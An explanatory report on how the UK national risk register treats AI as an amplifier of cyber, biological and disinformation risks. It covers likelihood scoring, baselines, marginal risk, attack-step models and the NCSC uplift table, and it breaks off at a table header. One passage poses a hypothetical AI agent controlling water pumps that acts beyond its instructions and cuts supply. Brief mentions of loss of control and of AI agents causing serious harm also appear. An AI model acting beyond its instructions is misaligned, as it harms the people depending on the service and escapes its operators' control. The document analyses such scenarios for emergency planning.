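# Treating AI as an amplifier of existing cyber, biological and disinformation risks in government risk assessment

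## National risk registers and what it means to treat AI as an amplifier

A national risk register is a government's published list of serious emergencies that could strike the country, each scored separately for likelihood and impact. Typical entries include floods, pandemics, power cuts, terrorist attacks and cyberattacks. Ministries, local emergency services and the companies that run power grids and reservoirs use the list to decide what to prepare for. The UK, which discloses an unusual amount about its method, published its latest edition in July 2026.

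UK officials assess how artificial intelligence (AI) affects the emergencies already on the list, including whether it makes a cyberattack on a water company more likely, a biological attack more deadly, or election interference more effective. The government's guide to that edition does not name AI as an emergency. AI is instead treated as an amplifier, meaning something that makes a listed event more likely or more harmful without being a listed event itself. This approach is convenient for reasons largely unrelated to AI, but there is a standing worry that no entry may cover harms that begin with an AI system rather than a familiar kind of attacker.

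### How the UK makes its register

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of the National Security Risk Assessment, a classified document on the most serious risks to the country. The two have matched closely only since 2023, when Oliver Dowden, then deputy prime minister, wrote in the register's foreword that it was based directly on the classified assessment for the first time. As of the UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025), officials reassess risks more often, in what the government calls a dynamic process.

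Every entry has a risk owner, the department or other public body that assesses the risk and plans for it. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, which dates from the 2023 edition and is more detailed than the 2026 guide, describes the owner's work. The owner first writes a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of the event, excluding highly unlikely extremes. For example, Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* summarises the 2026 scenario for a cyberattack on water infrastructure. An attacker gets into a water company's operational technology, the computers that run its physical equipment, and releases destructive malware. The company can no longer see or control its systems. A large population loses water and wastewater services, people die or fall ill, and recovery may take several months.

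The owner then estimates the chance that this particular scenario will happen at least once within a fixed period. For accidents and natural hazards the period is five years. For malicious risks it is two, because, as the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains, malicious threats can change much more quickly. The percentage falls into one of five likelihood bands:

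| Score | Chance of the scenario happening at least once in the period |
|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.2 to 1% |
| 3 | 1 to 5% |
| 4 | 5 to 25% |
| 5 | over 25% |

The top band starts as low as 25% because everything on the register is fairly improbable. The government's guide describes a 5 to 25% chance of a new pandemic as "High", while Infosecurity Magazine reports the same band for the water attack as "highly unlikely". Both labels are correct, because "High" compares the risk with others on the register and "highly unlikely" describes the probability in ordinary terms.

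Weather records and engineering models help estimate the likelihood of floods and power cuts. They are less useful for attacks, which depend on somebody deciding to act. For malicious risks, the risk owner therefore assesses the attackers' intent, their capability and the vulnerability of likely targets, and combines the three into a single percentage. Most claims about AI as an amplifier enter the register at this step. For example, a tool that helps an attacker find software flaws raises capability, and a water company that connects a poorly secured AI system to its network raises its own vulnerability.

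AI can also lower the estimate because defenders use it too, so a risk owner who counts only what attackers gain will overstate the change. In a ministerial statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) reported that two pilot programmes had used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 code repositories across 18 government departments.

The percentage is the likelihood of one severe scenario, so everyday threats can change a lot without affecting it. If AI tripled the number of fraudulent emails that reach water company staff, but none of the extra emails brought anyone closer to the control systems, the likelihood of the worst case would not change.

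The impact scale runs from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic), with limited, moderate and significant in between. The owner considers seven kinds of harm: to human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, international relations and the environment. Each gets a score from 0 to 5, and the Cabinet Office combines the scores into one figure.

Outside panels from industry, charities, universities and government then challenge the work, looking for weak evidence, uncertainty and inconsistent scoring. For the 2023 edition, the Cabinet Office organised some panels by theme, such as cyber risks or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and others by type of impact, such as damage to essential services. This arrangement suits specialists on pathogens or power grids, but AI touches many themes at once, so it comes before several panels, each of which sees part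 of it.

The results are plotted on a grid of likelihood against impact, with lines around each point to show how uncertain the risk's owner is. In the public 2023 edition, the Cabinet Office merged some of the most sensitive risks into groups and plotted only the average of each group. If AI had sharply raised the likelihood of one scenario in a group, the group's point would have moved by only a fraction of that increase.

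### Acute risks, chronic risks and amplifiers

The register covers acute risks, which are discrete, time-limited events that call for an emergency response, such as a flood or a terrorist attack. Chronic risks are continuous, long-term problems that gradually weaken security, the economy or ways of life. In its guide, the UK government gives climate change, antibiotic resistance and "the evolving impact of artificial intelligence" as examples. A chronic risk does harm of its own and can also make acute risks worse, as when a warming climate makes floods more frequent.

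The system therefore officially includes AI, but as a chronic risk. The practical effect is easier to see in three sentences that an assessor in the department responsible for water might write.

- *"Attackers who use AI are more likely to reach a water company's control systems, and will do more damage once they are inside."* Here AI is an amplifier. The event is still the cyberattack on the register, with the same owner and the same emergency plan, and the assessor's task is to decide whether its likelihood or impact score should change.
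- *"Over the next ten years, water companies will come to depend on AI systems from a handful of suppliers."* This is a chronic risk. Nothing happens on any particular day, so there is no event to which the assessor could attach a percentage. The dependence may still matter to the cyberattack entry later on, if it gives attackers more to exploit.
- *"An AI agent that manages a company's pumps acts beyond its instructions and cuts off the supply."* An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with little human supervision, and this sentence describes an AI-specific risk: the cause lies in the system's own behaviour. Raising the score for a cyberattack would be a mistake, because nobody attacked.

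The register may still cover the rogue pump controller. It has a separate entry for the failure of water infrastructure and the loss of drinking water, and people without water need tankers and bottled supplies whatever caused the failure. But the likelihood given for that entry will reflect AI failures only if its owner thinks to include them and has some basis for an estimate. The risk is assessed over five years, so the owner would also have to judge how water companies will be using AI agents several years from now, which is a longer forecast than the cyberattack requires.

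### How the UK's position developed

The UK government set out the idea of AI as an amplifier in 2023, in *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, though "amplifier" is not a formal category in the UK's risk assessment method. The assessment, which drew on research, intelligence and expert opinion, judged that by 2025 generative AI (systems that produce new text, images, audio or video) would be "more likely to amplify existing risks than create wholly new ones". It also called generative AI a force multiplier that would spread capability to less skilled attackers and increase the speed, scale and sophistication of their attacks.

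The sentence claims less than it seems to when quoted alone. It makes a comparison, so it leaves room for new risks. It also covers only one family of AI systems, excludes military uses and stops at 2025, so its forecasts can now be checked against events. The same assessors thought it almost certain, which the document defines as a 95 to 100% probability, that threats nobody had anticipated would emerge. Their list of leading risks also included some that the word "amplifier" describes poorly, such as new weaknesses in organisations that adopt AI, including corrupted training data and hijacked outputs, and careless use by a large organisation that sets off cascading failures with no attacker involved.

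The register of the same year added little. The government had just removed chronic risks from the classified assessment, so the public version no longer covered them either. The Cabinet Office's methodology still listed some examples of chronic risks, including AI, and noted that advances in AI had implications for both chronic and acute risks, for instance by increasing disinformation.

In 2025 the UK government gave these long-term problems their own assessment, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which covers 26 of them. The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science decided against scoring them by probability because they judged that such methods work less well for systemic, enduring problems. They reviewed the literature, ran workshops on possible futures, and then mapped which chronic and acute risks were most likely to interact.

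The map for AI has seven links. Five lead to other chronic risks: organised crime, fraud, disinformation, the dominance of large technology companies and harm to vulnerable people. The other two lead to acute events on the register, namely cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Each link has a short note. According to one, AI "could be used to orchestrate increasingly sophisticated cyber attacks", and another lists bioweapon design as a possible use of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. Disinformation fits this scheme awkwardly because it is itself a chronic risk, and AI is linked to an acute event such as a disrupted election only through it. The map doesn't give the size of any link, so a risk owner can use it to see where to look for an effect of AI but not to decide how much to add to a score.

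The rest of the chapter on AI deals largely with harms that do not amplify any emergency, such as biased decisions, lost jobs and a shrinking tax base. These harms are poorly suited to emergency planning, and the UK's method does not treat them as emergencies.

A rule for risk owners connects the chronic analysis to the register. The UK government states in its 2026 guide that, at every update, owners "must also evidence how chronic risks" show up in acute events, interact with them and make them worse. It gives AI, climate change and reliance on global supply chains as examples. In March 2026, before the guide was published, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis described the rule in almost the same words in a parliamentary answer (Jarvis, 2026, *National Security*), but gave only climate change and supply chains as examples. The rule already covered AI then, as one of the 26 chronic risks,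 and by July the government was naming it explicitly.

This is the closest the UK comes to a formal requirement to treat AI as an amplifier, and on paper it is strong because it applies to every risk owner at every update. However, the published wording requires owners to produce evidence without specifying what form it should take. A department could comply with a paragraph of description or a revised percentage, which would affect the register very differently.

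### The 2026 register

The 2026 edition contains 87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios, 95 in all. An earlier edition had 89 risks in nine themes, according to the Cabinet Office. One entry has gone, the disruption of Russian gas supplies, because the UK now depends on them much less. Defence Online (2026) counted seven additions. The government's guide and the press coverage between them name eight:

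- a cyberattack on data infrastructure
- a disruption of data infrastructure without an attack
- a cyberattack on water infrastructure
- a cyberattack on police systems
- a "digital resilience failure", meaning a mass outage of the kind that a faulty CrowdStrike update caused in July 2024
- interference in the democratic process
- serious disruption to the criminal justice system
- accidental damage to the national gas transmission network

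Infosecurity Magazine reports that the three cyberattacks have the same scores, with a likelihood of 5 to 25% over two years and a moderate impact. A moderate impact covers up to 200 deaths, up to 400 other casualties and costs in the hundreds of millions of pounds. The magazine gives much wider ranges for a digital outage, with a likelihood from 1% to over 25% and an impact from moderate to catastrophic.

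The entry on democracy, the headline of the Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026), covers attacks on election infrastructure, a deteriorating online information space, the intimidation of candidates or voters, and the theft and leaking of sensitive material, along with foreign involvement in any of these. AI-generated disinformation would fit under the online information space as one of several factors, which will make its share of the risk hard to isolate.

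The UK government's guide mentions AI in two places, a passage on chronic risks and the duty of risk owners, and a paragraph on technology. In the second, the government says it will keep monitoring how AI affects the risks on the register. Its only example is that AI can automate the launching of cyberattacks, which makes them faster and more efficient and lowers the barrier to entry. On the day the guide was published, Darren Jones, the Chief Secretary to the Prime Minister, told Parliament that AI gave criminals new ways to carry out cyberattacks. According to MLex's *AI, cybersecurity at center of UK resilience plan* (2026), a progress report on the government's resilience plan, released at the same time, attributed an increase in the speed and scale of attacks to frontier AI.

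None of the eight additions has an AI system as its cause, but AI helped put some of them on the list. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Jones told Parliament the update was necessary because of the spread of AI and the growing dependence of critical infrastructure on computer systems. In its guide, the UK government links the digital failure entry and the two data infrastructure entries to a reliance on vulnerable technology, which it attributes to advances in technology and AI. It also cites past incidents, including reported cyberattacks on the water sector for the water entry and the 2024 outage for the digital failure entry. Relying on past incidents is a sound way to avoid speculation, but it works better for amplified versions of past events than for events without precedent.

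The omission of AI-specific events was deliberate. In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next edition would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the minister replied that the register already referred to AI as a chronic risk, and that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology kept a separate AI risk register that included loss of control (Jarvis, 2026).

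Since July the government has taken some steps towards planning for serious incidents caused by AI agents. On 12 October Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament that officials were developing plans for how government should respond "when AI agents cause serious harm". Such an incident could unfold faster and more widely than the major incidents that governments are set up to handle, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Serious harm caused by an agent over hours or days is an acute event by the government's own definition, but its published guide still classes AI among the chronic risks.

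Comparison with other countries is difficult because not all of them have an instrument like the register. The US intelligence community publishes an annual threat assessment, which is more a survey of adversaries and their capabilities than a scored list of emergencies. According to a commentary, PRIA's *2026 Annual Threat Assessment*, the 2026 edition presents AI and quantum computing as central to strategic competition between states and treats the possibility that hostile hackers have already positioned themselves inside American infrastructure as a separate concern. Like the UK, the US considers AI through existing rivals and threats, but its approach is looser because listing AI as a field of competition does not require anyone to estimate how it changes the likelihood of a given attack. The *2025 National Cyber Risk Assessment* (2025) from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre covers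 only cyber risk and is to provide the basis for the country's next cyber strategy. It can address AI's effect on cyberattacks, but AI's effect on a biological attack has to be assessed elsewhere.

### The administrative case for the practice

The main reason for the UK's practice is that emergency plans deal with consequences. The Cabinet Office means the register to be a "cause-agnostic" basis for planning, with a representative set of events rather than a full list of what could go wrong. A hospital without running water needs the same water tankers whether the attackers wrote their malware by hand or used an AI system. Stockpiles and response teams serve many kinds of emergency, and a scenario is added only if its impacts would be substantially different or it would need significantly different planning. AI in general meets neither condition, but a particular use of it might. The Cabinet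 Office very much seemed to be claiming that one does when it warned in October about the speed and spread of an incident involving AI agents.

A drawback of planning around consequences is that it favours response over prevention. Tankers can deliver water whatever caused a supply failure, but preventing the next failure depends on the cause, and AI developers, not water companies, control some of the measures that would stop an AI-assisted attack. Baroness Coussins, who chairs the House of Lords National Resilience Committee, made a broader version of this complaint to ministers in July 2026. Witnesses had told the committee that the UK's system was heavy on response and recovery and light on planning and preparedness, according to its *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026).

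The government wants the department that knows a sector to be answerable for the risks in it. In June 2026 Dame Angela Eagle, the security minister, told the Commons that the classified assessment "embeds clear accountability" for lead departments across all risks, in an exchange reproduced in Westminster Brief's *National Resilience Planning* (2026). Three weeks later she defended the arrangement before the Lords committee, arguing that a central emergency body would have to be ready for everything without the specialist knowledge. Roger Hargreaves, who runs the Civil Contingencies Secretariat in the Cabinet Office, added that departments would come to see resilience as somebody else's job if it sat in a separate structure. The same argument applies to AI. If AI had its own entry and owner, the officials responsible for water, health and elections could feel free to ignore it.

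The drawback is that each owner looks only at its own risk. When a committee member asked about AI, disinformation and cyberattacks in a single question, Eagle replied that disinformation was a social media issue and that the government needed to look at the two threats in slightly different ways. She is plainly right when it comes to planning a response, but one improvement in AI systems can raise both risks at the same time, and no owner is responsible for noticing that. However, after the Covid-19 pandemic the Cabinet Office became co-owner of catastrophic risks that cut across departments, and Hargreaves offered this as proof that the government will adjust the model when it has to.

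Listing AI-enabled attacks separately would also count the same risk twice. The Cabinet Office does not give this reason in its published method, but it follows from the way the register works. Suppose a cyberattack on water infrastructure has a 10% chance of happening within two years, and half of that probability comes from attacks that rely on AI. If the register listed "cyberattack on water infrastructure" at 10% and "AI-enabled cyberattack on water infrastructure" at 5%, a reader who took them for separate risks would prepare for too many attacks. The register can tolerate some overlap. It already has two entries that end in a loss of water supply, one for infrastructure failure and one for a cyberattack, but they do not count the same event twice because one begins with a fault and the other with an attacker. An AI-enabled attack, however, is already included in the cyberattack entry.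 The pump controller that acts beyond its instructions is not an attack, so double counting is no reason to leave it out of the register unless the owner of the infrastructure entry has already counted it there.

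## Setting the baseline and finding the steps that AI changes

To assess how AI changes a listed event, a risk owner first needs a definition of the event, a set of actors whose attacks count, a time period and a baseline, which is the likelihood and impact of the event without the AI capability in question. The register defines the event through the reasonable worst-case scenario and sets the period, which is two years for a malicious risk. The owner still has to choose the actors and the baseline.

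The choice of actors matters because the same tool helps some actors much more than others. A program that drafts convincing emails could help an amateur a great deal but do little for a foreign intelligence service that already employs people to write them. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, therefore describe each scenario by its actor, target and type of attack. For cyberattacks they use a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND, which runs from hobbyists to the most capable states. Their lists yield 560 combinations, from which they drop the implausible ones, such as a hobbyist attacking a well-guarded defence site, and favour those in which AI is likely to matter. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, ended up with nine scenarios. In two of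 them, which resemble the UK's water entry, a group one level below the top of the RAND scale breaks into an infrastructure operator's office network and crosses from there to the machinery.

### Three baselines

Suppose, with invented figures, that the water attack would have a 4% chance of happening within two years without AI, 6% with the AI available when officials last scored the register, 9% with today's AI, and 10% after the release of a more capable model. The amplification factor is the likelihood with AI divided by the baseline likelihood, so it depends on which baseline the owner picks.

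| Baseline | Comparison | Amplification factor | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI at all | 9% against 4% | 2.25 | Showing how much of today's risk comes from AI |
| AI available at the last scoring | 9% against 6% | 1.5 | Updating the register |
| Today's AI | 10% against 9% | 1.1 | Deciding what to do about the new model |

All three factors are correct, but only one applies to the existing score. An owner who reads that AI has multiplied the risk by 2.25 and applies that to the existing 6% gets 13.5%, which counts AI's earlier contribution twice. An owner who applies the 1.1 gets 6.7% and misses most of the increase. If whoever produced the existing score had ignored AI, the no-AI baseline would be right. The owner therefore needs to know how much of AI's effect the score already includes, but the UK's published rule on evidencing chronic risks does not specify a baseline.

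A no-AI baseline is also getting harder to estimate. Murray and colleagues built theirs largely from two or three years of incident statistics, because they judged that attackers had made little use of AI in that time. As evidence, they noted that in February 2025 the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet could do only 5% of the tasks in BountyBench, a set of exercises based on real software flaws. That argument doesn't hold for 2026. An owner can now use either recent incidents, which already reflect AI, or older ones, which reflect attackers and defences that have since changed.

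Even the old figures rest on limited data, because attackers mostly reveal their successes and victims often keep quiet. Expert review can catch some mistakes. When Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity reviewer, he objected to all three. But they tested only one person, and a reviewer who starts from someone else's estimates may stay too close to them.

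Whatever baseline an assessment uses, it needs to give the starting level of risk alongside the factor by which AI multiplies it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) illustrates this by comparing heart attacks with shark attacks. Heart attacks are far more common causes of death, so a 5% rise in them would kill many more people than a 5% rise in shark attacks. Similarly, doubling a 0.1% chance adds 0.1 percentage points, while doubling a 10% chance adds 10.

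### Marginal risk and its critics

Researchers and AI companies usually discuss baselines in terms of marginal risk, the extra risk a model creates beyond that from search engines, textbooks and other existing tools. The term became more common during a dispute over open models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. Some researchers had warned that open language models would provide accurate information about dangerous pathogens. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) replied that this information was already on the internet, so analysts had to show what the models added.

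"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" proposes a six-step assessment. The analyst identifies the threat and who is behind it, establishes the existing risk and then the existing defences, looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, asks how easily defences could adapt, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. Six of the seven studies the paper checked against these steps were incomplete. Their findings could still be correct, but they could not demonstrate an increase in risk.

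Their own two trial runs gave very different results. They found little marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws, because attackers and defenders had long had tools for that. They found considerable marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people, which open models had made much easier for non-experts to produce. The judgement about software flaws assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not shift dramatically. It applies to the models of early 2024, and an assessor in 2026 would have to redo it.

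AI companies have since taken up the idea. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that by October 2025 at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI, for example, allowed itself to relax its safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous model with weaker ones, provided that doing so did not meaningfully raise the overall risk. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the baselines in use as inconsistent, and according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still make no systematic comparison with existing tools.

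The most common criticism is that a baseline which moves with each model hides cumulative growth in risk. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario, in which a series of minor additions amounts to a substantial increase. For example, suppose that each new model raises the likelihood of an attack by 10% over the model before it, and that an assessor ignores any change below 20%. No release crosses that threshold, yet after ten releases the likelihood is 2.6 times what it was. If the baseline were fixed at the start, the second release would cross the threshold, with a rise of 21%. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of this kind of exponential growth when existing models are used as the baseline.

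A risk register is less exposed to this problem than a company's release decisions, because each entry gives a total likelihood. If the owner records every small increase, the 6% on file becomes 6.6%, then 7.3%, and about 15.6% after ten updates, so the entry shows the full increase. The growth goes unrecorded if the owner judges each increase too small to record, leaves the score at 6%, and at the next update compares the newest AI with AI that the score doesn't reflect. To avoid this, the owner has to always compare the newest AI with the AI that the score reflects, however old it is.

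Governments should also be careful with developers' claims about marginal risk. If three models would each help an attacker equally well, withdrawing any one of them would change nothing, so each has a marginal risk of zero, even though the three together may have made the attack much more likely. A developer can therefore truthfully report that its model adds nothing to what is already available, but a risk owner can't conclude from this that AI has no effect on the scenario.

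Williams and colleagues point out that even the developer's claim holds only if attackers know about the rival model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using two models together. They think the last condition is unlikely to hold. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to giving marginal risk any official standing because it justifies risk-taking. This seems a fair complaint about release decisions, but a risk owner still needs some kind of comparison to separate AI's effect from everything else that has changed.

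### The routes by which AI acts

Once the baseline is fixed, the owner can identify which steps in the scenario AI changes. Uplift is how much better an actor performs a task with AI than with the best tools it would otherwise have. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes capability uplift, which lets more people launch sophisticated attacks, from throughput uplift, which increases the scale and speed of attacks. For a register, it helps to separate six routes by which AI can affect a scenario, because they affect different parts of the estimate.

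| Route | Where it enters | Example for the water attack |
|---|---|---|
| More attempts | Attempts per year | A group that attacked one company at a time attacks ten |
| More capable actors | Attempts per year, from a new group | Criminals who used to stop at office computers try for the pumps |
| Higher success at a step | The probability of that step | Malware gets past detection software more often |
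| Greater harm per success | Impact | Attackers pick out the equipment that takes longest to replace |
| Greater speed | Attempts, step probabilities or impact | Attackers reach the controls before staff notice them |
| Better defence | Any of these, downwards | The company finds and repairs the flaw first |

Speed affects risk by allowing more attempts in a year, improving the odds of finishing before anyone intervenes, or leaving less time to limit the damage. A risk owner who counts those effects and then adds a separate amount for speed is counting it twice.

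When AI brings in new actors, a risk owner who looks only at success rates can be misled. Suppose skilled groups make 4 attempts a year and succeed in 0.2% of them, which gives an expected 0.008 successes a year. AI then draws in less skilled groups, which make 16 attempts a year and succeed in 0.05% of them, adding another 0.008. The expected number of successes has doubled, but the average success rate has fallen from 0.2% to 0.08%, so attacks appear to be getting less effective. Estimating each group separately and adding up the results avoids this error.

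The harm from a successful attack depends partly on the country it hits. In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) propose measuring how vulnerable a society is, how well it can cope with a shock and how well it can adapt in the longer term. When they tried the method on Australia, they could collect indicators but had no agreed standard of adequate resilience to use as a baseline.

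Because defenders use AI as well, the register should record the net effect. If AI raises the chance that malware goes undetected from 10% to 20%, and AI-based monitoring then lowers it to 8%, the net factor for that step is 0.8 and the attack becomes less likely. Murray and colleagues left improvements in defence out of their models, assuming that attackers would adopt AI faster, so their results are closer to a gross effect. The baseline must treat attackers and defenders the same way. An owner who removes the attackers' AI but not the defenders' will start from too low a likelihood and overstate the amplification.

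### Multiplying the steps

A serious attack usually requires several steps, and failure at any one of them ends it. This gives a simple formula:

*successes per year = attempts per year × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ*

Each *p* is the probability of completing one step, given that the attacker has completed the steps before it. The amplification factor is then the product of the separate changes:

*amplification factor = (new attempts ÷ old attempts) × (new p₁ ÷ old p₁) × … × (new pₙ ÷ old pₙ)*

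To estimate expected harm, the owner also multiplies by the change in harm per success. Because a probability can't exceed 1, a step can improve by a factor of at most 1 divided by its starting probability. For example, a step that already succeeds 80% of the time can improve by a factor of at most 1.25.

Take an attack with four steps.

| Step | Probability at the baseline | Largest possible improvement |
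|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 times |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 times |
| 3 | 0.1 | 10 times |
| 4 | 0.05 | 20 times |

With 4 attempts a year, the formula gives 4 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.008 successes a year, or one every 125 years on average. If AI makes step 1 certain and raises the chance of passing step 2 to 0.8, attackers complete the first two steps 80% of the time instead of 40%, and the yearly rate doubles to 0.016. If AI instead raises only the chance of passing step 4, from 0.05 to 0.2, attackers still fail that step four times out of five, but the yearly rate quadruples to 0.032. The change to step 4 therefore adds more risk, even though a demonstration of AI performing the easy steps flawlessly would look more impressive.

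Steps 3 and 4 are bottlenecks because most attempts at them fail, which limits how often the whole attack succeeds. A low probability leaves room for AI to raise it, but the owner still has to find out whether AI helps with that particular step. In its 2023 assessment, the UK government judged that dependence on physical supply chains would almost certainly continue to impede the use of generative AI for sophisticated physical attacks. If step 4 consists of obtaining a controlled material, better advice from a chatbot could leave the 0.05 probability almost unchanged.

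Rodriguez and colleagues identify bottlenecks mainly by looking for the stages that take attackers the most time, effort and expertise. The two approaches can identify different steps. Finding a previously unknown software flaw can take months of expert work, but a well-funded group may nearly always manage it eventually. The step's probability of success is then close to 1, and AI can hardly raise it. But if AI cuts the months to days, the same group can attack far more often and poorer groups can afford to start, so the effect appears in the number of attempts.

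Unlike a probability, the number of attempts has no upper limit. Increasing it from 4 a year to 40 multiplies the result by ten even if AI doesn't improve any step. Estimates of this number are also the least reliable. The nine experts whom Murray and colleagues consulted disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the probabilities of individual steps. The upper limit on probabilities may explain part of that difference.

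### Where the multiplication misleads

The steps of an attack are seldom independent. Suppose attackers complete each of two steps 90% of the time at the half of water companies that are poorly defended, and 10% of the time at the half that are well defended. Each step succeeds 50% of the time on average, and multiplying the averages gives a 25% chance of completing both. The true figure is 41%, because most attackers who complete the first step are inside poorly defended companies, where the second is also easy. Using conditional probabilities solves this, and Murray and colleagues ask their experts for them, but public statistics rarely include them.

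AI creates another dependence between steps because one skill, such as writing code, may help at several of them. If an owner assumes that AI improves three steps by a factor of 1.5 each, the combined factor is 3.4. If the true factor is only 1.2 at each step, the combined factor is 1.7. The owner has then overestimated all three steps, so the errors compound, whereas independent errors might have partly cancelled out.

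AI can also lead attackers to choose a different path. Murray and colleagues model one path for each scenario, which keeps the work manageable but can miss such a switch. Suppose the usual path succeeds in 0.2% of attempts and a neglected alternative in 0.05%. If AI raises the alternative's success rate tenfold, to 0.5%, and attackers switch to it, their success rate becomes 2.5 times what it was, but a model of the usual path shows no change. If AI only doubles the alternative's success rate, to 0.1%, attackers stay with the usual path and the improvement has no effect.

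Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, object more fundamentally to formulas of this type. Attackers, unlike earthquakes, investigate their options, wait for a good moment and may even react to the defender's own risk assessment. In one example, a terrorist must choose between plan A, with a 30% chance of success, and plan B, with a 60% chance. The defender expects plan B and protects only against that. But a terrorist who can find out in advance whether plan B will work has a 40% chance of learning that it won't, and will then turn to plan A. Under the casualty figures Brown and Cox assume, protecting against both plans would save an expected 576,000 lives, compared with 540,000 for protecting only against plan B.

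If the terrorist can investigate both plans, the chance of any attack drops from 100% to 72%, because there is a 28% chance that neither plan would work. Brown and Cox count this as the case with the lowest risk. However, every attack that goes ahead now succeeds, so the chance of a successful attack rises from 60% to 72%. AI that helps attackers scout their targets could likewise reduce attempts while increasing successes, and an owner who tracked attempts would conclude that the threat was falling.

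Failed attackers may also try again. An attacker with a 5% chance at the last step who can make ten independent tries has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. If AI lets attackers make more tries, they can get past a bottleneck more often even if the odds of a single try don't improve. Better odds per try also make less relative difference to attackers who can retry. Raising the chance per try from 5% to 20% quadruples the success rate of someone with one try, but multiplies the success rate of someone with ten tries by only 2.2, from 40% to 89%. How many tries an attacker gets depends on the step. Guessing passwords may allow thousands, while a failed attempt to take over a pumping station could alert the operator and end the attack.

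An amplification factor is undefined when the baseline is zero. Murray and colleagues give the example of unskilled hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium processing plant, which they assume does not happen at present. If AI made such attacks possible, the owner would have to divide by zero to calculate the factor. The same problem arises with loss of control over an AI system, which Murray and colleagues note has no baseline without AI. In both cases the owner has to estimate the likelihood directly because there is no past rate to multiply.

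## Measuring AI's effect on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure

The water attack in the UK register would be hard to carry out, because the attackers would have to get from a company's office network to its pumps and cause damage that takes months to repair. Even so, the 2026 edition puts its likelihood at 5 to 25% within two years and rates its impact as moderate.

That impact score could rise. In the same edition, the UK government raised its separate entry for water infrastructure failure to catastrophic, because further analysis had shown much larger effects on essential services than expected. The government warns in its guide that an outage lasting weeks or months, or affecting hundreds of thousands of customers, may overwhelm the standard response, and officials may then consider evacuations. AI that helped attackers prolong an outage could therefore matter as much as AI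 that helped them gain access.

The owner of this entry can estimate AI's effect on it using intelligence analysts' judgements, tests of AI models on simulated networks, and the record of real attacks. At the end of 2026, these sources disagree. The tests show AI's capabilities increasing very rapidly, but the number of recorded attacks has barely changed.

### The NCSC's table of uplift

The judgements come from *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in January 2024. The NCSC is the government agency that assesses cyber threats and advises organisations on defending against them. Its report draws on classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic work and open sources. The NCSC sorted attackers into three groups and graded how much AI would help each with five activities by 2025.

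| Activity | Highly capable states | Other capable states, firms that sell to states, organised criminals | Less skilled hackers for hire, criminals and activists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researching the target | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
| Deceiving staff and obtaining passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant uplift, from a low base |
| Making malware and other tools | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift, from a low base |
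| Moving through a network once inside | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | No uplift |
| Copying data out | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

The grades rise from minimal to moderate uplift, then to plain "uplift", and finally to significant uplift. This order is easy to misread because "uplift" ranks above "moderate uplift".

The table is useful because it separates actors and steps. For the water attack, the pattern of grades matters more than any single one. AI helped most with deceiving staff, which gets an attacker into the office network, and very little with moving onwards from there, which an attacker would have to do to reach the pumps. AI helped every group copy data out, but the water scenario doesn't depend on stolen data. No row covers taking over or damaging industrial equipment. An owner who relied on the table in early 2024 could have justified a small increase, mostly at the first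 step.

The grades have no numbers, so it is impossible to say how small the effect is. Suppose "moderate uplift" applies to two steps of an attack that has a 6% chance of happening. If the phrase means that each step succeeds 1.2 times as often, the chance rises to about 9%; if it means twice as often, to more than 20%. "From a low base" makes the effect even harder to estimate, because a novice whose success rate rises tenfold, from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, still almost always fails. The table also leaves out how many attackers are in each group and how often they try.

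For highly capable states, the NCSC's entry for malware is a "realistic possibility" of uplift, which is a probability, while the cells around it describe an amount of uplift. The NCSC explained that such states might hold enough malware to train a specialised AI model, but it didn't estimate how much uplift that model would provide.

For the whole table, the NCSC also assumed that no significant breakthrough in transformative AI would occur in the period. It expected better defence to offset some of the effect, but said more work was needed to understand how much.

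### What "highly likely" means

The NCSC states its predictions in the fixed vocabulary of UK intelligence assessment, in which each term stands for a range of probability:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
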